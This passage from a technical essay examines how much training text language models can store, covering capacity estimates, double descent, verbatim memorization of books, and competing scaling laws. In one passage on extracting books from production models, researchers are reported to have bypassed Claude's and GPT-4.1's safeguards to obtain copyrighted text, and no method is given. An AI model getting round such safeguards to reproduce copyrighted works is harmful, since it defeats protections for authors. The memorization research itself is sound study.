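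Of the two assumptions, 2 bits per token is the less certain. A good model's loss on text it has not seen is a rough upper estimate of *h*, because a better model may predict some of what this one can't. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the basic process behind modern AI as training a compressor, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) treats pretraining loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text. Pachocki and Kaplan, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, each published a curve of their company's loss over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. We can't infer the loss on web text from this trend,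 but it suggests that estimates of *h* will fall as models improve. The small network that Zeitoun and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens had a loss of 3.6 bits per token. Large models have considerably lower losses, so 2 bits is a reasonable middle value.

The table shows how many times larger the training text is than what each of the two models can store, under different assumptions. Each row changes only what it names and keeps the other assumptions at their starting values.

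| Assumption | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values (3.6 bits per parameter, 2 bits per token) | 1,040 | 8.6 |
| 2 bits per parameter, as for facts | 1,875 | 15.5 |
| 5 bits per parameter, as for recurrent networks | 750 | 6.2 |
| 1 bit per token | 520 | 4.3 |
| Half of the tokens are repeats | 520 | 4.3 |
| 5 bits per parameter, 1 bit per token and half repeats | 190 | 1.6 |
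| 16 bits per parameter, 1 bit per token and half repeats | 59 | 0.5 |

No plausible assumption brings the smaller model near 1. The larger one stays above 1 unless we assume that all 16 bits of each weight store data, which no experiment has come close to achieving. But more modest assumptions together bring it down to 1.6, where it matters a good deal whether, say, 10 or 15 trillion of a developer's tokens are really new.

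The larger model would almost certainly be a mixture-of-experts model, and the calculation counts all its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found some support for this when they tested mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts. These models used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token but stored only 1.3 times less than ordinary models of the same total size. If we reduce the capacity by the same factor, the ratio for the larger model rises from 8.6 to 11.

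The budget also depends on a long extrapolation. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in networks of up to about 20 million parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model is 400 times as large, and the trillion-parameter model is 50,000 times as large. This hardly matters for the smaller model, because its text far exceeds even the counting limit. The larger model would need 31 bits per parameter to store its text, or about 16 if each token carried only 1 bit, so the counting limit doesn't settle the matter and we have to rely on the extrapolation.

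The extrapolation is more credible because several of these studies found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, in networks with quite different designs, and because large models keep storing more as they grow. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters factual questions of increasing obscurity, and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If the largest networks stored far less per parameter than smaller ones, we would expect this rise to flatten out. But accuracy doesn't convert neatly into bits. Li's method can estimate a model's size only to within a factor of about 3, so it could easily miss a twofold change in bits per parameter.

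In ordinary pretraining, networks probably store well under 3.6 bits per parameter. Most passages appear only a few times, not hundreds or thousands, and they are mixed with a lot of useless text. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts, seen 100 times each, fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token at the start of the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of 2. The budget therefore probably overstates how much networks can store.

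A network's capacity also limits how much it can gain by memorizing particular passages. Each bit used to store a passage lowers the total loss by at most one bit, so even if Llama 3 8B used its whole capacity this way, its average loss would fall by only about 0.002 bits per token. The limit is 0.23 bits for the trillion-parameter model and was about 2 for GPT-3. Training lowers the loss by far more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a network that has learned nothing has a loss of nearly 17 bits per token, and a good one gets down to perhaps 3. Over 15 trillion tokens, that saves about 7,000 bits for every bit that an 8-billion-parameter network can hold. Most of what such a network stores must therefore be useful many times over, whether it is word frequencies, common phrases, widely repeated facts or general procedures.

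## What a network keeps when it cannot store everything

An 8-billion-parameter model can hold perhaps a thousandth of the information in its training text, so it must either learn short descriptions that each cover many passages or leave material out. Only learning short descriptions supports the argument from compression. The most controlled evidence on which happens comes from small networks that researchers deliberately filled to capacity.

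### Filling a network with real text

After measuring capacity on random strings, Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on web text. They cut the text into 64-token passages, removed duplicates, and trained small transformers on collections of different sizes.

To separate what a network had stored from what it could work out, they used a reference model, a larger network trained on much more text, to stand in for general knowledge of the language. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the small network gives to a passage *x*, and *p*ref(*x*) is the probability that the reference gives it, the small network's example-specific information about *x* is

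max(0, log₂ *p*(*x*) − log₂ *p*ref(*x*)) bits.

Suppose the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage. If a small network needs only 150, it must have stored about 50 bits of information specific to that passage. A network that needs 230 bits gets a score of zero.

As the collection of passages grew, the example-specific information rose until it neared the capacity measured on random strings, and later fell. The loss on unseen text got worse as the collection approached the network's capacity, then dropped quickly once the collection exceeded it. The turning point came at roughly 100,000 passages, depending on the number of parameters, which is about what a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter implies. Those passages contain 6.4 million tokens. If each token carries 4 bits for networks this small, the passages hold about 26 million bits, enough to fill 7 million parameters.

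Morris and colleagues also gave the networks the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they produced the rest exactly. Networks trained on very small collections did this for every training passage. As the collections grew, the success rate fell until it almost equaled the rate on 10,000 passages that the networks had never seen. Some text is predictable enough to complete without having read it, and the networks trained on large collections could complete little else.

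A related test extends the result to larger models. Membership inference uses a model's loss to guess whether a passage was in its training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts how well this works from the model's capacity and the amount of training data, then checked it on a network with 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for three sizes of training set, where 0.5 is random guessing, and they measured 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. It also predicts that membership inference does no better than random guessing on an average passage when a model was trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as nearly all current dense models were.

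### Double descent

The rise and fall in test loss is a case of double descent, the pattern behind Hubinger's claim that a larger network can be simpler than a smaller one. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data falls while it picks up real patterns, rises as it starts to fit noise, then falls again. The error peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit all its training data. The older picture of learning had a single U-shaped curve, without the second fall. Two papers from 2019, one by Belkin and colleagues and one by Nakkiran and colleagues, made the second fall widely known. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that adding data can make a model worse.

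The peak in test error is sharpest in very simple models. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) presents simulations with 512 training examples in which test error jumped at 512 parameters, the point where training error reached zero.

Fitting a straight line, which has two parameters, gives an idea of why adding data can make a fit worse before making it better. If you have one data point, lines of every slope pass through it, and a method that favors small parameter values will choose a gentle slope. Two points determine the line completely, so any error in measuring them affects the slope, which can be wildly wrong if the points are close together. With twenty points, the line can't pass through them all, and the errors largely cancel.

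Comparing the number of examples with the number of parameters works when each example supplies one number. A passage of text supplies many bits and a parameter stores a few, so Morris and colleagues measured both the data and the network's capacity in bits. They found that test loss started to improve when the data began to exceed that capacity.

They suggest, as "one theory", that a network that can no longer store passages one by one has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalization. If so, their experiment shows the compression argument working on a small scale. The best evidence for the theory is that the turning point depends on the number of parameters. If only the amount of text mattered, networks of every size would reach the turning point with the same amount of text.

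But the experiments measured losses and did not look inside the networks for anything shared. The same rise and fall appeared when the networks were trained on random strings, which have nothing in common. There, the fall probably means only that the network stopped making confident wrong guesses about unseen strings. The peak therefore marks the end of successful memorizing, and only the lower loss on real text afterward shows that the network has learned general patterns.

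The training also repeated passages far more often than ordinary pretraining does. Each run lasted a million steps of 2,048 passages, so a network trained on 100,000 passages saw each one about 20,000 times. With fewer repeats, a network may learn general patterns from the start without ever filling its capacity with memorized passages.

### Is it the shortage or the repetition?

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into two numbers and then reconstruct the list. Each number in the list was zero 99.9% of the time. When trained on a handful of lists, the network gave each list its own direction in the two-dimensional space, spaced like the corners of a regular polygon. When trained on many thousands, it gave directions to positions in the list instead, which also works for lists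 outside the training set. Test loss peaked at training-set sizes in between, a pattern known as double descent.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the result, tested two explanations for when the network switches. It might switch when the training examples no longer fit, or when each position has appeared often enough, in different combinations, for training to tell it apart from the others. Jermyn varied the weight decay, which should change how many examples the network can fit, and the switch did not move. When Jermyn varied how often each position was nonzero, the switch moved, and it came when each position had appeared about ten times.

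Adding text to a network of fixed size uses up its capacity, but it also repeats every useful pattern more often, and either could bring on the change. Recurrence is therefore a real alternative to the idea that a full network is forced to share. This explanation has limits too, because Jermyn's curves lined up less neatly in networks with more than two hidden dimensions, and weight decay changes capacity only indirectly. In the experiments on text, the number of parameters affected the results, which suggests that capacity matters there, though recurrence may matter too.

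### Leaving things out

The toy network trained on many lists favored general features, but it represented only five of the 10,000 positions. It arranged those five in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest.

A full network gains most by keeping whatever saves the most loss per bit of storage. Suppose an item takes *c* bits to store and saves *b* bits of loss each time it is useful, which happens *n* times in the training text. Each stored bit then saves *nb*/*c* bits of loss. If nothing else predicts the item, as with a phone number, *c* is about equal to *b* and the saving is about *n*. A phone number that appears once therefore saves only about as many bits as it takes to store, while one that appears 1,000 times saves about 1,000 bits for every bit stored. A method for adding numbers that took 10,000 bits to store and saved 5 bits on each of a million sums would save 500 bits for every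 bit stored.

A network that cannot store everything gets the lowest loss by keeping the items that reduce the loss most per bit. Gradient descent does not calculate which items these are and may end up far from the best selection, but it does reduce the loss, so we should expect something similar. A shortage of parameters then favors rules that apply often over facts that appear rarely, but not over facts that appear very often. In the example, storing the much-repeated phone number reduces the loss more per bit than storing the rule for addition.

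Lossy compression saves space by discarding detail. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of a phone photograph, which takes up about 25 megabytes in raw form and 3 as a JPEG. The JPEG format discards fine variations in color that people hardly notice. A language model that compressed in this way would discard detail that doesn't help it predict the next words.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning is Forgetting*, using models whose developers had published snapshots from throughout training. They estimated two quantities using mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Complexity is the information that a network's internal activity carries about the text it has read, and expressivity is the information that this activity carries about the text to come. A network that kept only what helps prediction would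 have equal amounts of both, so the researchers score each network by the ratio of expressivity to complexity, with 1 as the ideal.

In OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, both kinds of information grew early in training. Around the time the loss stopped falling quickly, the network began to slowly lose information about its input, and the ratio moved toward 1. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same. The 1-billion-parameter version showed the same early growth, but then it fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the ideal.

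The smallest model had the fewest parameters for its data but compressed worst, which fits poorly with the idea that scarcity forces compression. It also devoted more of its capacity to individual tokens and less to their context. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a network may need a certain number of parameters to compress well. Across 47 open models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with the average of six benchmark scores, so models with a poor ratio tended to perform poorly.

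However, the measurements describe the network's internal activity while it reads, not the number of bits in its weights. A network with compact activity can still have plenty of unused storage. Conklin and colleagues also base their estimates on 10,000 web documents and on contexts of at most four tokens, which are good for comparing models but not for counting bits. Earlier researchers disputed whether the slow compression phase happens in all networks, and some found that networks can generalize without it.

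### Facts and procedures

A full network can treat different kinds of knowledge differently. Nobody can work out from general principles the year in which a particular museum opened. If we know only that it was between 1500 and 2025, the exact year takes about 9 more bits, and a network has to store them. Procedures, such as parsing a sentence or following an instruction, leave room for improvement, because a better training recipe might find a shorter way to do the same thing. (Whether such procedures amount to general algorithms is a separate question.)

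Li built the Incompressible Knowledge Probes to measure factual knowledge alone, so the test leaves out questions whose answers a model could compute. Its 1,400 questions are divided equally among seven levels of obscurity. An AI model wrote most of the easy ones. Li based the harder ones on facts such as founding years from Wikidata, a public database, and on records of computer scientists. A typical hard question names a little-known researcher and asks for the person's field and one real paper or system.

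Across 93 open models, a straight-line fit on the logarithm of model size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This agrees with the other evidence that experts can store facts even when most tokens bypass them.

Li also found that models of a given size have not become measurably better at recalling facts, which matters more for the question of scarcity. Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy rose by 0.0013 a month after allowing for size, an increase Li could not distinguish from zero. Over two years, that would be a gain of 3 percentage points, or 8 at the top of Li's range of uncertainty.

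Relative to their size, models have improved much faster on benchmarks than in factual recall. Li cites the "Densing Law", a trend other researchers described in 2025, in which models' capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Li calculates that if factual recall had followed this trend, accuracy would have risen by about 31 points in two years. The trend may be overstated. In Li's own example, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard exam questions, which implies a doubling about every 11 months. Even that slower pace is far faster than the improvement in recall.

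Benchmark scores have risen without a matching gain in knowledge of obscure facts, as we would expect if networks were full. Developers have trained recent models on far more text per parameter than older ones, and models with spare room should have learned more obscure facts from it. But developers may have filled the extra text with code, mathematics and synthetic exercises, which would raise benchmark scores and teach few obscure facts. Scarcity also need not have caused the higher scores, since better data and better training after pretraining can raise them in networks of any size.

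Li's method also produces part of the result. Li dropped any question that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a more capable one got wrong, which tends to strengthen the link between size and accuracy. The straight line comes partly from the design too, because accuracy at each level of obscurity follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, and averaging seven such curves, spread across different sizes, gives something close to a line. Neither choice would obviously hide an improvement over time, so the flat trend seems more reliable than the R².

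Li, the only author, who works at Pine AI, also used the line in reverse to estimate the sizes of 97 closed models from their answers. The method has a threefold error, so a model estimated at 1 trillion parameters could have anywhere from roughly 330 billion to 3 trillion. Models that often refuse to answer will look smaller than they are. Several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open model in the set, but the error is too large to determine whether any of them has spare capacity.

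### Whole novels in networks that are too small for their data

Large models can nevertheless recite long passages word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, repeating the test every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was above 0.1%. This is a strict standard, because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

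Most models had memorized little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of its training data. But the share varied widely from book to book. The table shows, for two books, the share of passages that each model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

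| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Given only the first few words, Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book, and the result scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. As a check, Cooper and colleagues tried books published after the Llama models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, they found nothing they would count as memorized.

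Some commercial models have also reproduced most of a book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, all models from 2025. They recovered 4% from GPT-4.1, but it refused to continue after the first chapter, so that figure is weak evidence of how much it had stored. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Most attempts with other books yielded 10% or less.

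Exact matching also misses some stored text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had practically no chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing to within five small edits. The study found that larger models are generally more likely to reproduce text this closely.

The models still did not have room for all their training data. A novel of 100,000 tokens, at 2 bits per token, takes up 200,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B can hold about 250 billion bits, enough for more than a million such novels. Its training text of about 15 trillion tokens is as long as 150 million of them. On the same assumptions, the 0.6% of Books3 passages that Cooper and colleagues could extract would come to about 1,200 novels, or 0.1% of the model's capacity. A network can therefore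 reproduce some popular books while storing almost none of its training data word for word.

### How repetition buys storage

The memorized books are mostly famous ones, which are copied and quoted all over the web. The seven largest models in Cooper and colleagues' study, from several companies, had all memorized the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain widely quoted lines. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could still reproduce a few parts of one test book. Those parts were quotations, including verses from the King James Bible, that also appear in many other places.

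Popular and obscure material differ in many ways besides repetition, so these cases don't isolate its effect. In a controlled experiment, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025, *Hubble*) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They chose at random whether each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens in total.

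Models memorized more when the training data contained more copies of an item. After training on 16 copies of an invented biography among 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model could almost always supply a missing detail when given the rest. Sixteen copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens, so memorization depends on how often an item appears relative to everything else. The larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. We would expect roughly this pattern if items competed for limited space and repetition made an item more useful to store.

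When Jermyn trained the toy network of Henighan and colleagues with one example included five times among 30,000, the network represented that example with its own direction and lost one of its five general features. A repeated example can therefore take up space that a general pattern would otherwise occupy.

Whether a network keeps an item also depends on when the item appears in training. Wei and colleagues inserted the same items at different stages. Items inserted only in the first quarter of training were not retained by the end, while items inserted only in the last quarter were retained better than items spread throughout. A shortage of space could explain the forgetting, with later text overwriting earlier text. But each training step changes weights that earlier items depend on, which can cause forgetting even in a network with room to spare, so the result is only weak evidence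 of a shortage.

Dilution also doesn't explain everything about real models. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on many times more text than Llama 1 65B and is only slightly larger, yet it memorized far more of *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues found the same trend across Meta's other models, with newer ones usually memorizing more of particular books than older ones of similar size. They point to choices made in training, such as how thoroughly a developer removes duplicates. A larger collection dilutes a book only if the number of copies doesn't grow in proportion.

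Repetition can lead a network to store something very narrow. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, some test questions that had appeared in the training text even once became easier for the models, but other questions from the same tests mostly did not. On one test of resolving pronouns, the models did worse on slightly altered versions of memorized questions than on questions they had never seen. When Wei and colleagues inserted many rewordings of each biography instead of exact copies, the models could answer questions phrased in new ways. At high numbers of repetitions, the larger model also recalled details from a name alone more accurately when trained on rewordings than when trained on identical copies.

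## Reading the parameter term of a scaling law

The storage budget shows that a small overtrained network cannot hold its training text, but not how much better the network would predict if it were larger. Researchers can measure that with scaling laws, which they fit to the losses of many networks of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. If overtrained networks are short of parameters, the law should predict a clearly lower loss for a larger network trained on the same text, and only a slightly lower loss for the same network trained on more text. These predictions depend on how the law divides the loss between size and data, and recent papers divide it differently.

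### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the final losses of their training runs with the formula

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *L* the loss in nats per token. The other five letters are constants, chosen to match the measured losses. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word. *A*/*N*^α is the parameter term, which shrinks only when the network grows. *B*/*D*^β is the data term, which shrinks only with more text.

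The formula rests on a decomposition. Call the best possible predictor of text *f*\*, the best predictor that a transformer with *N* parameters can implement *f*_N, and the network that training actually produces *f*. Then

*L*(*f*) = *L*(*f*\*) + [*L*(*f*_N) − *L*(*f*\*)] + [*L*(*f*) − *L*(*f*_N)].

The first bracket is the parameter term, the extra loss that a network of that size would have even if it were perfectly trained. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the extra loss from a model being too small to represent all the patterns in language. The other bracket is the data term, which covers the limited number of training steps as well as the limited text.

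The parameter term concerns the prediction of text in general, including text the network has never seen, and its definition doesn't involve storing the training data. The term is above zero for every finite network, so every network is parameter-limited in a trivial sense. The important quantity is the size of the parameter term relative to the data term.

### Where compute-optimal training sits

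Training costs about 6*ND* operations, so on a fixed budget a network 1% larger gets about 1% fewer tokens. The larger size lowers the parameter term by α percent of its value, and the lost tokens raise the data term by β percent of its value. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β.

The loss is lowest when the developer can't reduce it further by moving some of the compute budget between network size and text. At that split, the parameter term equals β/α times the data term, and because the fitted exponents α and β are close to each other, the two terms are nearly equal. Solving for *N* gives a network size that grows as the budget to the power β/(α + β), which is about one half, so a developer with four times the compute should roughly double both the network and the text.

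In a compute-optimal network, having too few parameters thus already adds about as much to the loss as training on too little data. Training on more data than is compute-optimal shrinks the data term but leaves the parameter term unchanged.

### Llama 3 8B under three sets of constants

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio of tokens to parameters in three ways. Two gave about 20, but the third, the formula with its original constants, implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original data points from a published chart, reading each loss from the color of its dot. When they fitted the formula again, they got about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

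They traced the discrepancy to two errors. Hoffmann and colleagues had printed β as 0.28 when their fit gave 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, which explains their oddly narrow error bars. Error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Of the five constants, only *E* and β changed by a statistically significant amount in the new fit. *B* rose fivefold, but its estimate is very uncertain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method against perturbations and found that its recommendations for compute-optimal training were robust.

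The table applies each set of constants to Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. With the replication's constants, for example, *N*^α is about 2,780, so the parameter term is 482/2,780, or 0.173.

| Constants | *E* | *A* | α | *B* | β | Parameter term | Data term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.175 | 0.084 |
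| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.178 | 0.072 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 | 0.173 | 0.032 |

The parameter term barely changes from the top row to the bottom, while the data term falls by more than half. The original runs included networks of up to 16 billion parameters, so 8 billion is within the range used to fit the formula. But those runs used at most about 500 billion tokens, and Llama 3 8B was trained on 30 times as many. Its data term is therefore extrapolated far beyond the fitted range, and small changes in β can alter it a great deal.

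In all three rows, the network's size still limits the loss more than the amount of text does. With the replication's constants, doubling the network would lower the loss by 0.037 nats, and doubling the text would lower it by 0.007. With the original constants before rounding, the gains are 0.037 and 0.013. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the replication's constants give a parameter term of 0.081 and a data term of 0.075, so doubling either the parameters or the tokens would help about equally.

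### Why adding the terms is in doubt

The Chinchilla law adds a parameter term to a separate data term, so it implies that doubling the size of an 8-billion-parameter network lowers the loss by 0.037 nats whether the network was trained on 10 billion tokens or 15 trillion. That is hard to believe if the gain comes from relieving a shortage of parameters, because a network trained on less data should benefit less from extra ones.

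Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues tested in *Skaling* (2026) whether size *N* and data *D* affect the loss *L* independently. If they do, the effect of changing *N* cannot depend on *D*, so the mixed derivative ∂²*L*/∂*N*∂*D* must be zero everywhere. The researchers estimated this derivative on Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. It was nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative, which means scaling size and data together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains combined. The additive law also made systematic errors at the corners of the grid, where networks were very large or very small for their data.

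Their alternative law, which they call Skaling, adds one constant, an exponent *k* on the sum:

*L* = (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k* + *E*.

With *k* = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. Videau and colleagues fitted both laws to part of the Farseer runs and part of 134 runs of their own, then predicted the runs they had left out. Their fits gave *k* between 0.31 and 0.45.

| Held-out runs | Chinchilla law, average error | Skaling, average error |
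|---|---|---|
| Farseer, larger networks | 1.48% | 0.47% |
| Farseer, more text | 1.98% | 0.88% |
| Farseer, well beyond the grid in both | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Their own runs, larger networks | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| Their own runs, more text | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Their own runs, well beyond the grid in both | 5.17% | 0.70% |

On the original Chinchilla measurements, however, Skaling predicted larger networks slightly worse than the Chinchilla law did, and the fitted *k* was about 0.77, much closer to the additive law. Videau and colleagues suggest that training recipes explain part of the difference between datasets, because poorly tuned learning rates and batch sizes can change how network size and data appear to interact. Their own runs are better evidence of how well-trained networks behave, because they tuned the settings for each size and token budget.

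### A law in which the scarcer input dominates

Huang and colleagues fitted an equivalent law to runs that reach much higher ratios of tokens to parameters than the original Chinchilla runs did. For an ordinary transformer trained on text it sees once, the law is

*L* = 0.5 + (*X*^3.75 + *Y*^3.75)^(1/3.75), with *X* = 1.75/*n*^0.112 and *Y* = 1.40/*d*^0.126.

Here *n* is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings, in units of 100 million, and *d* is the number of tokens in units of 10 billion. *X* depends only on model size and *Y* only on data. The exponent 3.75 couples them, and its reciprocal, 0.27, plays the same role as *k* in Skaling.

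When the coupling power is large, the reducible loss is close to the larger of the two terms. Suppose that *X* is 0.3 and *Y* is 0.1. Adding them gives a reducible loss of 0.4, which unlimited text would lower to 0.3. The coupled formula gives 0.301, so unlimited text would lower the loss by only 0.001. Under this law, when a network is short of either parameters or text, adding more of the other barely lowers the loss.

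Huang and colleagues fitted the law to models of 60 million to 271 million parameters, trained on 12.5 to 1,600 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. The fitted law predicted the losses of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3%. A version that added the terms instead of coupling them had a typical error on the fitted runs about three times that of the coupled version.

To measure which shortage matters more, they define the weight

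*w* = *X*^*q* / (*X*^*q* + *Y*^*q*),

where *q* is the coupling power. Lowering *X* by 1% lowers the reducible loss by about *w* percent, and lowering *Y* by 1% lowers it by 1 − *w* percent. For Llama 3 8B, *X* is 1.07 and *Y* is 0.56, so *w* is 0.92. For Chinchilla, *X* is 0.84 and *Y* is 0.75, so *w* is 0.60.

The same weight can be calculated for the other laws. In the additive law, *q* is 1 and *w* is the parameter term's share of the reducible loss. In Skaling, *w* is *A*/*N*^α's share of the sum inside the brackets.

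| Fitted law | GPT-3 (1.7 tokens per parameter) | Chinchilla (20) | Llama 3 8B (about 1,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Additive, Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Skaling, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Skaling, Videau and colleagues' own runs | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Coupled, Huang and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

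The Skaling rows come from rounded coefficients, so their second decimal is uncertain.

Every law puts most of the weight on size for Llama 3 8B and on data for GPT-3. The weights vary most for Chinchilla, because the laws give different compute-optimal ratios. Under each law, minimizing loss at fixed compute sets the weight on size to β/(α + β), which is between 0.46 and 0.55 in all five rows. So a compute-optimal network is about half limited by its size under every law, but whether Chinchilla is compute-optimal depends on the law.

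None of these laws was fitted to runs that match Llama 3 8B in both size and tokens per parameter. The original Chinchilla runs include networks of that size but stop at 341 tokens per parameter, as Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. Huang and colleagues' runs come close to Llama 3 8B's ratio, but their largest model is about a tenth of its size. The two sets of runs have different gaps but lead to the same result, so it is unlikely that either gap alone produced it.

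The laws agree much less on the size of the parameter term in nats. For Llama 3 8B, it is about 0.17 in the additive fits, while *X* is 1.07 in the coupled one. Much of the difference comes from *E*, the constant loss floor. A constant and a term that falls very slowly can't be distinguished using runs on small networks, so a fit can assign the same loss to either. When Huang and colleagues required *E* to be at least 0.5, their fit put it at 0.5. When they removed the limit, *E* fell to between 0 and 0.3, α also changed, and the fit was just as good. The parameter term is therefore not an absolute measure of how much loss comes from having too few parameters.

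The predicted gain from more text varies much less. Unlimited text would lower Llama 3 8B's loss by 0.024 nats under the coupled law, by 0.032 under the replication of the Chinchilla law, and by 0.072 with the unrounded original constants. Under the coupled law, doubling the network would lower the loss by 0.075 nats, about 11 times as much as doubling the text.

The coupled law also behaves as expected if the network is short of parameters. If the same 8-billion-parameter network had read only 160 billion tokens, doubling its size would lower the loss by 0.051 nats instead of 0.075. Overtraining therefore increases the benefit of extra parameters under this law, whereas under the additive law it only reduces the loss caused by limited data.

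### Fits that cannot separate size from data

A scaling law can fit its runs very well and still divide the loss wrongly. Many developers train every model in a series at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so that *D* = *kN* for a fixed *k* (a ratio here, not Skaling's exponent). If α and β are equal, the Chinchilla law then reduces to

*L* = *E* + (*A* + *B*/*k*^α)/*N*^α.

Only the combination in brackets affects the loss, so the runs cannot determine *A* and *B* separately. With *k* = 20 and exponents of 0.35, the bracket equals 1,000 when *A* is 1,000 and *B* is 0, and also when *A* is 300 and *B* is 2,000. Both pairs fit every run in the series equally well, but data accounts for none of the reducible loss under the first pair and 70% of it under the second.

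Real exponents differ slightly, which in principle separates the terms. Kricheli and colleagues proved, for four different scaling laws, that the separation becomes very fragile as the exponents approach each other. They then trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, and compared two ways of choosing the runs. One used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other varied model size and token count independently on a grid. The grid gave better predictions for new runs in 97.3% of comparisons. On one dataset, the grid fit implied that the best network size grows as the computing budget to the power 0.68, while the fixed-ratio fit implied a power of 0.36.

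They also devised a test that developers can apply before training, using only the spread of the ratios. Of 24 published sets of runs, 11 passed. The original Chinchilla runs passed, while a series at ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200 failed. They conclude that nobody should state how much of the loss comes from size and how much from data unless the runs vary both independently, as the runs behind the table of weights do. But in published runs from other studies, which include larger models, grids did no better than fixed ratios on average, so a failed test is a reason for caution more than proof that a fit is wrong.

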